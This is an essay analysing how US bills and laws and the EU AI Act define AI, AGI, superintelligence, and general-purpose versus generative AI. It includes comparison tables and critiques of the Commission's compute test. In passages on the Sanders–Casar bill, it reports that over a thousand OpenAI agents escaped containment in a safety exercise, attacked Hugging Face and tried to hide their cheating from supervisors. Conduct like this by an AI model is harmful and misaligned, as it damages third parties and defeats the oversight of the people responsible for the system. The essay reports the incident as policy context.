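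Part of this argument is out of date. Chatbots hold conversations, write essays and pass professional exams, so a comparison with humans now fits some products on the market very well. But it still doesn't fit the plate reader or the credit-scoring model. A human-likeness definition, which in 2019 separated future systems from present ones, would now separate chatbots from narrow software. A law on unfair lending that relied on it would still not cover the credit-scoring model.

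### Four legal definitions and three programs

Statutes are worded more carefully than the policy documents. The best-known human comparison in American law is in the US defence act for fiscal 2019. Section 238(g) lists five kinds of system that count as artificial intelligence, and a system needs to fit only one. One kind is a system "designed to think or act like a human", such as a neural network, and another is a system "designed to act rationally". Both phrases echo headings in Russell and Norvig's textbook, so the human comparison probably came from computer science rather than news coverage. The other three are systems that learn from data, systems that solve tasks requiring human-like perception or cognition, and techniques that approximate "a cognitive task".

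A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain. The 2019 act gives neural networks as an example of systems designed to think or act like a human, which is odd because most of them are not built to imitate humans. Under the act, even a small network trained to predict when a pump will fail counts as such a system.

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, in the provision now at 15 U.S.C. 9401, drops the comparison with humans and largely follows the OECD's definition. It defines AI as a machine-based system that can make "predictions, recommendations or decisions" for objectives that people set, and that turns what it perceives into models by automated analysis. The House of Representatives used this definition in its proposed 2025 moratorium on state AI laws, where a broader definition would have blocked more of those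 laws.

The European Union never put a human comparison in its operative definition of AI. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act covered software built with any technique on an attached list. The list included machine learning and logic-based methods, but also "statistical approaches" and search and optimisation methods, which engineers and accountants had used for decades without calling them AI. The final Act has no list, and its definition depends on whether a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Under Recital 12, the definition should distinguish AI from simpler traditional software.

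Three everyday programs show how much the wording matters: a spreadsheet formula, a spam filter that learns from messages users have marked as junk, and a chatbot. The formula has two versions, one that adds up a column and one that fits a line to past sales and projects next month's.

| Definition | Formula that adds | Formula that forecasts | Spam filter | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US defence act, fiscal 2019 | Arguable | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
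| 15 U.S.C. 9401 | Not covered | Arguable | Covered | Covered |
| EU proposal, 2021 | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| EU AI Act, final | Not covered | Probably not covered | Covered | Covered |

It is arguable whether a formula that adds numbers counts as AI under the 2019 act, because arithmetic is a cognitive task and human clerks once did it for a living. A lawyer would answer that the formula computes the sum exactly and does not "approximate" anything. The forecasting formula clearly fits the 2021 European proposal, since drawing a line through data is a statistical approach. The final wording is more open to argument, because the formula does in a sense infer next month's figure. The Commission's guidelines on the definition, published in February 2025, settle most such cases by excluding ordinary spreadsheet software and very simple forecasting.

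All four definitions cover the spam filter and the chatbot. A definition that had only the human comparison might not cover the filter, because estimating from a message's vocabulary whether it is junk is nothing like reading it. The 2019 act covers the filter because it also lists systems that learn from data, so the human comparison has little effect on its scope. The chatbot raises a smaller problem under 15 U.S.C. 9401, which mentions predictions, recommendations and decisions but not content. The definition still covers a chatbot that writes a poem, because the chatbot predicts each word, but a reader has to know how the software works to see this. Both European versions mention content.

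The clearest correction is the change between the European versions. The 2021 list could have brought ordinary business software into an AI law, which would have been overreach, and according to Recital 12, the legislators meant to keep such software out. American legislators have mostly copied earlier definitions, including their mistakes. A 2025 bill on advanced AI repeats 15 U.S.C. 9401 nearly word for word, and a defence provision from the same year defines AI only by reference to section 238(g).

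### Bills that deny the likeness

Some state legislators compare AI with humans to deny a resemblance. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would declare AI systems "nonsentient entities" under state law, meaning that they have no experiences such as pleasure or pain. It would also bar the law from treating them as conscious and prohibit them from marrying, owning property or running a company. A Missouri bill introduced the same year was titled the AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act. The Ohio bill nevertheless defines AI by its likeness to humans, as software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions such as learning or problem-solving.

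The breadth of that definition hardly matters, because few people would object to Ohio declaring a spam filter nonsentient. The larger problem is that Ohio would be declaring as fact something that no accepted test can establish. Most researchers doubt that today's systems have experiences, but they can't be certain, and a legislature can't settle the question by vote. The declaration would also bind Ohio's courts even if the evidence changed.

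The bill's sponsors want a person or company to answer for what an AI system does, and a liability rule can achieve that without the declaration, whether or not the system feels anything. A Utah law from 2024 is better drafted in this respect because it makes no claim about experience. It forbids government bodies to grant legal personhood to AI, as well as to land, plants and bodies of water, among other things.

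### AGI and superintelligence in bill text

The human comparison has returned to Congress in bills about AGI and superintelligence, where it matters more because neither term has any meaning without it. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), part of the annual defence act, avoids the difficulty by leaving AGI undefined. It sets up a committee of senior Pentagon officials, who must write a policy for systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence" and assess any pursuit of AGI by adversaries. The only AI term it defines is "artificial intelligence", for which it adopts the five-part definition of 2019. It also uses "general purpose artificial intelligence" without defining it. An officer could easily take that phrase to mean the same as "artificial general intelligence", although general-purpose systems are already on the market and AGI is a contested label.

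An earlier version, the U.S. Senate's bill S. 2604, would have put the term AGI in the committee's name. The enacted law calls it the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee but keeps its duties concerning AGI. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, counts the provision among the group's successes. That is evidence of lobbying for the committee, but not that any particular claim about AGI produced the wording.

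An undefined term does limited damage in a provision like this, because the committee only has to meet, study and report by 31 January 2027. It could still waste the committee's time. If a Chinese company announced that it had achieved AGI by its own definition, the members would first have to decide whether that was what Congress had told them to watch for.

In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan of North Carolina proposed an amendment to the next year's defence bill. The U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) describes AGI as systems that "match or exceed human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". Its examples include cyber offence, persuasion, self-improvement, and chemical, biological and nuclear applications. The amendment would also have the defence department define several tiers of AGI, based on the abilities that matter most for national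 security. Comparing AI with experts sets a stricter standard than comparing it with people in general.

Superintelligence got a statutory definition in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced that September. A system would qualify if it showed all of three characteristics, or if somebody could "easily" modify it to show them:

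- It can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and toward broad objectives.
- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It can potentially change its own functions in ways that "could plausibly circumvent human control or oversight".

The word "match" sets a much lower threshold than the ordinary meaning of superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds people. A system that merely equalled people across most tasks would be AGI by many definitions, but under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill it would count as superintelligence if it also had the other two characteristics. The bill confuses the two categories, much as people do when they call a chatbot "general artificial intelligence", though its error would tend to make it cover systems early.

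The bill also presents a forecast as a fact. Its opening statement describes AI as advancing "toward human-level capabilities in virtually all domains". Many researchers expected this in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues still treated a slowdown as plausible in 2026. Neither that sentence nor the bill's definition of superintelligence imposes a duty. The companies' obligations apply to any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and failing to take part in government testing carries a fine of at least $1 million a day. The definition matters only to the Energy Department, which would advise Congress on how close systems were coming to superintelligence and propose ways to prevent or manage it, possibly including nationalisation.

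Blumenthal told the July 2023 hearing that people feared a device out of control, replicating itself, and the bill he co-sponsored two years later lists "self-replication capabilities" among the things the department must study. It is plausible that this fear led to the clause, but he is not on record as saying so. Other parts of the bill describe danger so loosely that they cover trivial faults. A "loss-of-control scenario" includes any system that behaves "contrary to its instruction", such as a chatbot that answers in English when asked for French.

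### The 2026 bill to ban superintelligence

A year later, on 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would make superintelligence a crime. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, reuses much of the Hawley–Blumenthal wording, including "match or exceed" and the clause on easy modification, but makes two important changes. It requires human-level ability only across "a broad range" of domains, where the 2025 text had "most". It also treats that ability as sufficient by itself, while the earlier bill required autonomy and the capacity for self-modification as well. A system can also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

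| Text | Compared with | How broad | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defence act, fiscal 2026 (AGI) | Not stated | Not stated | A committee studies and reports |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 (superintelligence) | "human cognitive performance" | "most domains or tasks", plus two other characteristics | The Energy Department studies and advises |
| Harrigan amendment, 2026 (AGI) | "human expert performance" | "a wide variety of domains" | The Pentagon studies and plans |
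| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 (superintelligence) | "human cognitive performance" | "a broad range of domains or tasks", or the ability to disempower humanity | A ban, with up to 20 years in prison |

The definition grew looser as the penalty grew heavier, which is the wrong way round.

News reports made the ban sound narrower than the sponsors' summary did. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), an Associated Press story, described the target as a system that "exceeds human cognitive ability". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also used "exceeds". Without the word "match", a reader would assume that a system had to surpass people before the ban applied. The Associated Press had the bill before its release, so the bill itself may differ from the sponsors' summary.

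For about a week, the administration used "superintelligence" to mean all AI, while two of its opponents used it to mean a prohibited kind of AI. The day before the bill was unveiled, President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" made it sound fake, according to Roll Call. Six days after the unveiling, the White House issued an order using his term, as reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026).

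Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders's announcement cited the hacking of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, by more than a thousand OpenAI agents that had escaped containment during a safety exercise. The attack was real and Sanders gave it as a reason for the bill, so its influence on the decision to propose a ban is documented. The attack cannot have produced the bill's definition, because Hawley and Blumenthal had published most of that wording about ten months earlier.

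Campaigners may also have influenced the American bill, though no link has been shown. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, describes parallel bills in the United States and Britain. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that the campaign group ControlAI said it was working with legislators in other countries on bans like the one proposed in Britain.

### Would today's models count?

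Today's models are hard to classify under any definition that compares AI with people, because their abilities are uneven. The systems that Bengio and colleagues called "jagged" solved Olympiad mathematics problems but miscounted objects in a picture. They could outperform almost anyone at one task and do worse than a child at another.

Existing AI systems arguably already meet the autonomy requirement in the Hawley–Blumenthal definition. In the Hugging Face attack, agents pursued a task through outside systems that nobody had prepared for them, though whether their objectives were "broad" is debatable. The self-modification requirement is easy to meet, because a system need only "potentially" have the capacity, and the result need only "plausibly" weaken human control. A model that writes good code could meet it. Axios reports that the agents in the attack tried to hide their cheating from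 their supervisors, which makes the worry about human control harder to dismiss.

The definition then depends on "most domains or tasks", and the bill does not specify which human AI should be compared with. Genewein and colleagues report that AI has translated a 500,000-line program into another programming language, which an average adult could not do. A specialist in each field is much harder to match, so the same model could meet the definition if compared with an average adult but not if compared with specialists.

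The bill also does not explain how to count domains. A developer could list research, drafting, scheduling and reading charts as four separate tasks that its model does unreliably, while a prosecutor could call all of them office work and then list fifty languages the model translates. It is also unclear whether a model "exhibits" an ability that it shows on the first try but loses when somebody rephrases the question. The clause on easy modification makes coverage more likely, because a developer can often improve results by letting a model check its own work several times.

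A developer could therefore plausibly argue that today's models fall outside the definition that uses "most domains" and compares AI with specialists. The Sanders–Casar summary uses "broad range" and compares AI with ordinary people, so it is hard to see how today's models could fall outside that definition.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The libertarian magazine opposes most regulation, but the wording supports its argument here. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems, and Roll Call reports that he spoke warmly of medical breakthroughs. Those statements describe his intent, but the summary's definition has no exception for a system that helps discover medicines if it also matches people across a broad range of tasks.

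### Too vague to enforce, or necessarily early?

One legal objection to such terms is that a criminal statute has to tell people in advance what it forbids. American courts strike down criminal statutes when ordinary people can't tell what they prohibit. Because the ban covers developing a superintelligent system as well as deploying one, a company would have to predict, before training a model, whether it would match humans across a broad range of domains. Nobody can predict that reliably, and a wrong prediction could lead to twenty years in prison.

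*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argues that words such as "superintelligence" distort how people understand computer systems and misdirect their concern, whether toward panic about rogue machines or toward utopian promises. The criticism of the language is fair, and the president's rebranding illustrates it, but it is a less convincing reason to dismiss the danger. After more than a thousand agents escaped a test and attacked a real company, worry about AI systems acting outside human control no longer depends on a metaphor. Writing about investment, Belsunces Gonçalves argues that promises survive failure more easily when the technology is vaguely defined. A law, however, needs a precise definition, because somebody must be able to show whether it covers a system.

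Supporters of a ban answer that waiting for a precise definition means waiting too long. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues that governments should act before another warning shot. If the danger is a system that people could no longer switch off, a law passed after it arrives may be useless. Some people inside AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said in a statement quoted by Cappelletti that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". Legislators also often use vague terms, such as "reasonable care", and leave regulators and courts to decide what they mean. Sanders and Casar would create a new department, with a board of scientific advisers, that could do the same for AI.

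The argument for acting early is sound, but it justifies naming the danger itself, and human-level ability is only a proxy for that. A system could match people in law, translation and accounting without threatening anyone, and banning it would be overreach. A definition based on general human ability would also miss a specialised biology model that can't write a letter but might help someone design a pathogen. The other half of the Sanders–Casar definition, the ability to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, though testing for it would be difficult.

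The bill also lists "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which according to Roll Call include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. The weapons criterion would cover the biology model if its help were substantial, which testers can roughly measure. Deception is a much worse criterion, because any chatbot that can write a convincing phishing email or bluff at poker has the capacity to deceive. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a group that favours limits on superintelligence, praised the sponsors for taking the subject seriously but declined to endorse the ban, saying that it needed a "more measured approach".

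## Did the EU AI Act confuse generative AI with general-purpose AI?

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines general-purpose AI models by their "significant generality", without comparing them to people. A model can have that generality without generating any content. But Recital 99 gives large generative models as an example, and under the Commission's July 2025 test, whether a model counts as general-purpose depends partly on what it can generate.

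The Act's definition of general-purpose AI is sound, and any confusion comes mostly from the Commission's use of the recital. National governments had been arguing about general-purpose AI for a year before ChatGPT's release, so the popular account that ChatGPT introduced it to the negotiations is wrong.

### What the drafts contained before ChatGPT

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use and had no category for general-purpose AI. Its definition of AI did list "content" among a system's possible outputs, alongside predictions, recommendations and decisions. But in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*, a Reuters story from spring 2023, Coulter and Mukherjee found that the 108-page proposal used the word "chatbot" once and that its references to AI-generated content were largely about deepfakes, meaning images or audio that impersonate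 people.

*Unveiling Hidden Assumptions* (Boine, 2025) traces the omission of general-purpose AI to product-safety law, under which regulators judge the safety of a product, such as a toy or a lift, against its "intended purpose". A language model has no such purpose. OpenAI's GPT-3 could already do many unrelated tasks when it came out in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act, but the Commission had settled on regulating by intended use in a white paper that February. The dates fit Boine's explanation that the Commission stuck to a plan it had made before GPT-3 existed, which is a different mistake from believing something false about GPT-3.

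As early as August 2021, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, warned that the proposal did not address models that cut across its high-risk categories. *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* (Uuk, 2026) describes how the Council, where national governments negotiate EU laws, then took up the issue. Slovenia, which held the Council's rotating presidency at the time, suggested in November 2021 that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. France went further in 2022 and proposed rules for such models separate from those for other AI systems. Uuk runs the institute's European policy work, so he has an interest in this account, but the Council's drafts confirm the sequence.

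He leaves out that Slovenia's draft came close to exempting general-purpose systems. Putting one on the market would not by itself have brought it under the Act, and the duties would have fallen on whoever gave it a regulated purpose. The institute wanted general-purpose AI covered, so it is unlikely to have been pleased. It plausibly influenced the French text, which put duties on the developers, but for the Slovenian text we can say at most that it may have helped to put the subject on the agenda.

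The position the Council agreed on 6 December 2022 defined a general-purpose AI system as one whose provider means it to carry out "generally applicable functions". The examples it listed were recognising speech or images, translating, answering questions, detecting patterns, and generating audio or video. Generation was one item among several. The Council counted a system as general if it could be reused in many settings, so a speech recogniser qualified even though it does one thing, because a phone maker, a hospital and a call centre could all use it. The final Act instead requires the model itself to do many things.

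OpenAI released ChatGPT six days before the Council of the EU adopted its December position, too late to explain the text. An earlier Council compromise (Council of the EU, 2022), on which governments had to comment by 2 September, already had rules for general-purpose systems. The December position also mentioned generative AI, but in its definition of AI. That definition, reproduced in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023), lists "content (generative AI systems)" among a system's outputs. The draft therefore used the two terms in separate provisions with separate meanings.

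Boine and Rolnick write that European policymakers noticed a significant gap after ChatGPT's release and then, late in the process, added provisions on general-purpose AI systems and foundation models. Boine repeats this account in her thesis two years later. The account is right about foundation models, but general-purpose systems had been in the Council's drafts since 2021. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, writes more carefully that models such as ChatGPT led lawmakers to add a parallel regime for models, which did come later than the provisions on systems.

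The companies were also lobbying before ChatGPT came out. In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a paper, which TIME made public the following June. In it, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. This was true, and it also suited the company because it moved responsibility to its customers.

### The "ChatGPT amendment" that came before ChatGPT

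In February 2023 the press reported that the European Parliament might class ChatGPT as high-risk. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, citing the news site Euractiv, described a compromise list circulated on 6 February that included a new category for generative AI systems like ChatGPT. Under the proposal, AI-written text that readers could mistake for human writing would be high-risk. *Artificial intelligence*, a note from the law firm Bird & Bird from the same period, described the target as systems that generate complex texts without human oversight. Patrick Grady of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, titled his response "ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage".

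The dates don't support that headline. *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, a commentary posted on LinkedIn, traced the proposal to amendments 3237 and 3238. Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, sponsored them with colleagues. Parltrack, a site that collects Parliament's records, dates Tudorache's committee amendments to 13 June 2022, more than five months before ChatGPT was released. Tudorache and Benifei carried the existing proposal into the February compromise, and reporters attached ChatGPT's name to it. ChatGPT may have helped the proposal survive, but it can't have been the origin.

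The amendments covered systems that generate complex text, such as news articles, novels and scientific papers, from limited human input when that text would "falsely appear to a person to be human generated and authentic". One version exempted text that a human had reviewed and for which someone held editorial responsibility, and the other exempted evidently artistic or fictional work. The rule concerned deceptive output, regardless of how many kinds of task a system could do. It would have made a small program that only wrote fake local news high-risk, but not a versatile model that sorted medical scans, contracts and satellite photographs.

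The LinkedIn commentary argues that ChatGPT was "obviously out of scope" because its users see the text in a chat window and know that a machine wrote it. A cautious company lawyer would have been less sure, because the "person" in the amendment could be somebody who later reads an article that the user has published. OpenAI asked officials to drop the amendment in a September 2022 paper, arguing that it could inadvertently cover the company's models. The commentary is more convincing about the structure of the high-risk list, which had eight specific areas of use, such as law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The amendments would have added a ninth called "Other applications", and the Commission could then have kept adding to it.

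Svenja Hahn, a German member of the European Parliament, told Reuters of calls "from outside and inside the Parliament" to ban ChatGPT or classify it as high-risk. The position Parliament adopted in June 2023 did not ban ChatGPT and left text generators off the high-risk list.

### Parliament's foundation models

The position of the European Parliament (2024), adopted on 14 June 2023 and published the next year, handled the relationship between generative and general-purpose AI better than any other version. It defined a foundation model as one trained on "broad data at scale", "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. All providers of such models would have had duties, and Article 28b added more for those whose models were used in "generative AI", meaning systems built to generate complex text, images, audio or video. These providers would have had to make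 sure that users knew they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

The larger category was defined by breadth, and generative AI was a smaller category within it, with duties suited to the problems it causes. The copyright duty addressed an existing dispute, since Getty Images was already suing the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Parliament's negotiators had also been warned against thinking only of chatbots. In April 2023 the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, argued in a brief with dozens of signatories that general-purpose AI was a broad category and that the Act should not narrow it to large language models. The institute recommended the Council's definition.

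ChatGPT's influence is easiest to see at this stage. According to Coulter and Mukherjee, generative AI had not featured prominently in lawmakers' plans as late as February. By June there was a full set of rules for foundation models, including one specifically for generative AI. Uuk argues that ChatGPT did not reveal the problem, but agrees that it made the problem politically impossible to ignore. It seems fair to say that the Council had the category before ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT led Parliament to attach much heavier duties to it.

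### The objection of November 2023 and the final text

In November 2023, near the end of negotiations between the EU institutions, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. They wanted "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" and argued that the risks lay in applications rather than the technology itself. Two of the most prominent European developers, Mistral in Paris and Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, had been making a similar case. The three governments were in effect defending the approach of the 2021 proposal, which regulated uses of AI but not models. They disagreed with Parliament about whether to regulate models at all, and were not confusing generative AI with general-purpose AI.

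The compromise of December 2023 imposed light duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those with "systemic risk". Article 51 defines that class by high-impact capabilities, and presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* reports that governments still considered reopening the negotiations before their ambassadors approved the text. Parliament approved it on 13 March 2024.

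The final text no longer uses the term "foundation model", and it splits up Parliament's sub-rule for generators. The duty to publish a summary of training content now applies to every general-purpose model, whether or not it generates anything. The labelling duty applies to systems that generate content, whether or not they are general-purpose. Under Article 50(2), as set out in Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), providers of any AI system, "including GPAI [general-purpose AI] systems", that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text must make the output detectable as artificial. The word "including" is good evidence that the drafters understood the difference between generative and general-purpose AI, because it makes sense only if some generators are not general-purpose.

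Recital 99 brings the two categories close together by using large generative models as its example of general-purpose AI models, because their flexible generation of content "can readily accommodate a wide range of distinctive tasks". Rodríguez de Las Heras Ballell (2025), in *Mapping Generative AI rules and liability scenarios in the AI Act*, notes that the Act never defines generative AI and only uses it as this example. She also reads the general-purpose category as the legislators' way of accommodating generative models.

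The recital is correct if read strictly. ChatGPT's model, for example, is large and generative, and it can do many different things. The recital is limited to large models and typical cases, so it does not imply that every generative model is general-purpose or that every general-purpose model is generative. Generating content is therefore not a test of whether a model is general-purpose, just as having wheels is not a test of whether something is a vehicle.

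However, the Council illustrated generality with speech and image recognition in December 2022, while fifteen months later the legislators used the generation of text, audio, images and video as their example.

### The Commission's test of July 2025

Article 3(63) defines general-purpose AI models without a numerical threshold that companies can check. The European Commission explains in its guidelines that it could not list every ability a general-purpose model must have, because such models vary too much, and that the many firms affected needed something simple. Its "indicative criterion" is that a model was trained using more than 10^23 operations and can generate language (text, code or speech) or make images or video from text.

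A second step allows exceptions. A model that meets the criterion is not general-purpose if it "exceptionally" lacks generality or can't perform a wide range of tasks, and a model that falls short of the criterion is general-purpose if it exceptionally has those qualities.

The examples in the guidelines make the first exception quite generous. Besides the speech transcriber, the Commission releases specialised models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold, if all they do well is one of these tasks:

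- turning text into speech
- increasing the resolution of an image, or filling in its damaged parts
- generating music from a written prompt that includes lyrics
- generating sound effects

Models for chess, video games and weather fail the criterion itself because they don't generate the listed kinds of content.

Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the versions, shows that the Commission's working paper of April 2025 suggested a compute threshold of 10^22 operations, a tenth of the final figure. The working paper presumed that a model meeting both the compute and generation criteria was general-purpose, unless shown otherwise. The Commission consulted the public for a month and published the higher figure on 18 July. It explained that several of the small models used to support the lower figure were research projects by universities and non-profit groups, and so were poor examples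 of what the Act should cover. The law firm Freshfields concluded that fewer models would qualify than companies had expected, but The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be.

The Commission derived the threshold from Recital 98's benchmark of a billion parameters. The compute used to train a language model is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens (word fragments). The Commission calculated this for a set of widely used models with about a billion parameters, and some results were above the threshold while others were below it.

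| Model in the Commission's annex | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Over 10^23? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (language) | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | No |
| C (language) | 600 million | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10^23 | Yes |
| E (language) | 1.7 billion | 36 trillion | 3.7 × 10^23 | Yes |

Model A has the most parameters of the eight models in the annex, yet it is the only one below the Commission's threshold. Providers' estimates may be off by 30%, but adding 30% would still leave it just short. Model C is well above the threshold with fewer parameters than Recital 98 specifies. So, at least for these two models, the threshold gives a different result from the recital it is meant to apply. The exception could bring model A back into scope, but it would be odd to treat a widely used language model of ordinary size as exceptional.

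### Five systems

We can apply the Council's 2022 definition, Parliament's 2023 definition and the Commission's test to five systems. We assume that training took 3 × 10^26 operations for the large chatbot model and 10^24 for each of the others. The fifth system is a broad model that does not generate content. It takes in text, photographs and scans and returns labels, matches or scores, and developers adapt it for search engines, medical software, factory inspection and many other uses. Boine gives a similar but much smaller real example, Google's BERT. Other developers can adapt this foundation model to many language tasks, but it is an encoder, which turns text into numbers for other programs to use, rather than a generator.

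| System | Council, 2022 | Parliament, 2023 | Commission's criterion | Result after exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcriber | Covered | Not covered | Met | Not covered |
| Image upscaler | Arguable | Not covered | Arguable | Not covered |
| Text-to-image model | Probably covered | Probably covered | Met | Covered |
| Large chatbot model | Covered | Covered | Met | Covered |
| Broad model without generation | Covered | Probably covered | Not met | Covered only by exception |

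In 2022, speech recognition was one of the Council's leading examples of general-purpose AI. The Commission now lists a speech transcription model among its examples of models that are not general-purpose AI, which is more sensible. The Commission's criterion alone would wrongly include this model, but the exception excludes it.

The Commission's treatment of the upscaler is slightly careless. The criterion mentions "text-to-image" generation, but an upscaler starts from an image. The Commission nevertheless reasons that the model meets the criterion because it can generate images, and that the exception then excludes it. A company that read the criterion literally would reach the same result without the exception. The slip suggests that the Commission's staff were thinking of generation in general and not of the particular kinds they had listed.

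Text-to-image models are hard to classify. The Commission concedes that they usually have a narrower range of abilities than language models, but counts them as general-purpose because they can make a wide range of pictures. Whether that is a wide range of tasks depends on how one counts, since drawing a logo, a floor plan and a fake photograph might be three tasks or one task with three subjects. In its examples, the Commission treats music generation as a "narrow set of tasks", even though one model can write a lullaby, a film score and an advertising jingle. I can find no principle in the guidelines that justifies treating image generation as general and music generation as narrow.

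One aim of the rules for general-purpose models is to let authors and artists learn what companies trained their models on. That is a good reason to cover image generators, however one counts their tasks, and an equally good reason to cover music generators. Given that aim, leaving out music generators is a gap. They remain subject to copyright law, but their providers don't have to publish a training summary under the Act.

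The gap is clearer for a broad model that does not generate content. The other main aim of these rules is to ensure that companies building products on somebody else's model get proper documentation from its developer. A hospital supplier that builds a diagnostic tool on the broad model needs this documentation at least as much as a shop that puts a chatbot on its website. The Act's definition covers the model, but the criterion suggests to the supplier and the developer that it is not covered.

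### Is generation a fair sign of generality?

The Commission defends the test mainly by arguing that models that generate language can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It adds, "No other modality confers such a wide range of capabilities." This is right about language models, and later developments have supported it, as they now write software and prove theorems. Whether a model generates language is a fairly good single indicator of the breadth of its capabilities.

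The Commission also stresses the criterion's limits. Its *General FAQ* explains that the test is "not an absolute rule" and that the guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. In the guidelines, the Commission calls compute an imperfect proxy and leaves room for benchmark tests later. Its research centre has published an outside study of the problem, *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025). A summary on the Commission's website is less careful. It gives the two-part test as the definition of a general-purpose model, without the word "indicative", and busy developers are more likely to read it than paragraph 20 of the guidelines.

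The exception for narrow models is also more likely to be used than the one for broad models. A company whose transcriber meets the criterion has good reason to claim the exception, since it removes paperwork, but a company whose broad model falls short has no reason to volunteer for regulation. Nobody will apply the second exception unless the Commission looks into the model or a customer uses the right to complain. Because companies assess themselves, I expect the overreach to narrow models to be corrected and the gap in covering broad ones to last.

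Boine and Rolnick's criticism is broader. A table of definitions in Boine's thesis describes generative AI as AI whose outputs are more complex than a number, label or recommendation, and a general-purpose system as one that can accomplish or adapt to a range of distinct tasks, perhaps including some that nobody trained it for. By those definitions, whether a system is generative doesn't determine whether it is general-purpose. Boine argues that generality should be measured by what people can use a system for, including activities that its developer never considered. This measure is closer to the Act's definition than the Commission's criterion is. But the Commission needed a criterion that hundreds of companies could check, and Boine's measure is much harder to apply because a developer can't count uses that nobody has thought of yet.

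Even specialists who define generative AI and general-purpose AI separately find it hard to keep the terms apart. *Why The AI Act Fails to Understand Generative AI* (Boine and Rolnick, 2025) is a journal article, and the title of the corresponding thesis chapter differs only in saying "General Purpose AI" instead of "Generative AI". The argument in the thesis is nearly all about generality.

Their main complaint would still apply if the test were perfect. They say that adding models with no specific purpose to a law based on purposes is like fitting "a square peg into a round hole". Boine gives the example of a schoolteacher who starts using a language model to grade pupils. On her reading, the teacher becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with duties such as risk management and technical documentation that no teacher could carry out. Many companion chatbots, however, are only lightly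 regulated, because companionship isn't on the high-risk list and the models behind them fall below the systemic-risk presumption. If she is right, the law overreaches in the first case and leaves a gap in the second, and neither problem depends on whether the model generates content.

### How strong is the link?

The claim at issue is that generative AI and general-purpose AI are the same, or nearly the same. This claim has not been shown to have influenced Recital 99 or the text-generator amendments, which were about deceptive writing and came before the ChatGPT headlines. The legislators' examples shifted from recognition to generation after ChatGPT, so its success plausibly shaped the recital, but that would not show that a misdescription did. Large language models were also the best example of a general-purpose model available in 2024, which explains the recital's wording as well as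 confusion would.

The Commission quotes Recital 99 as a basis for its 2025 test of who is covered. Half of that test comes from an example in the recital. The example is correct, and the test could have taken this form without anyone misinforming a legislator.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them, require changes or withdrawal from the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model did not change in 2026. It allows the AI Office, the Commission body that enforces these rules, to treat a broad model that generates nothing as general-purpose at any time. Uuk reports that the Office has more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent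 experts to advise it on classification. The Commission can also rewrite the criterion in its guidelines without asking Parliament, and it has promised to review the guidelines when experience or technology requires it.

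## What do laws on "generative AI" miss, and what do they sweep in?

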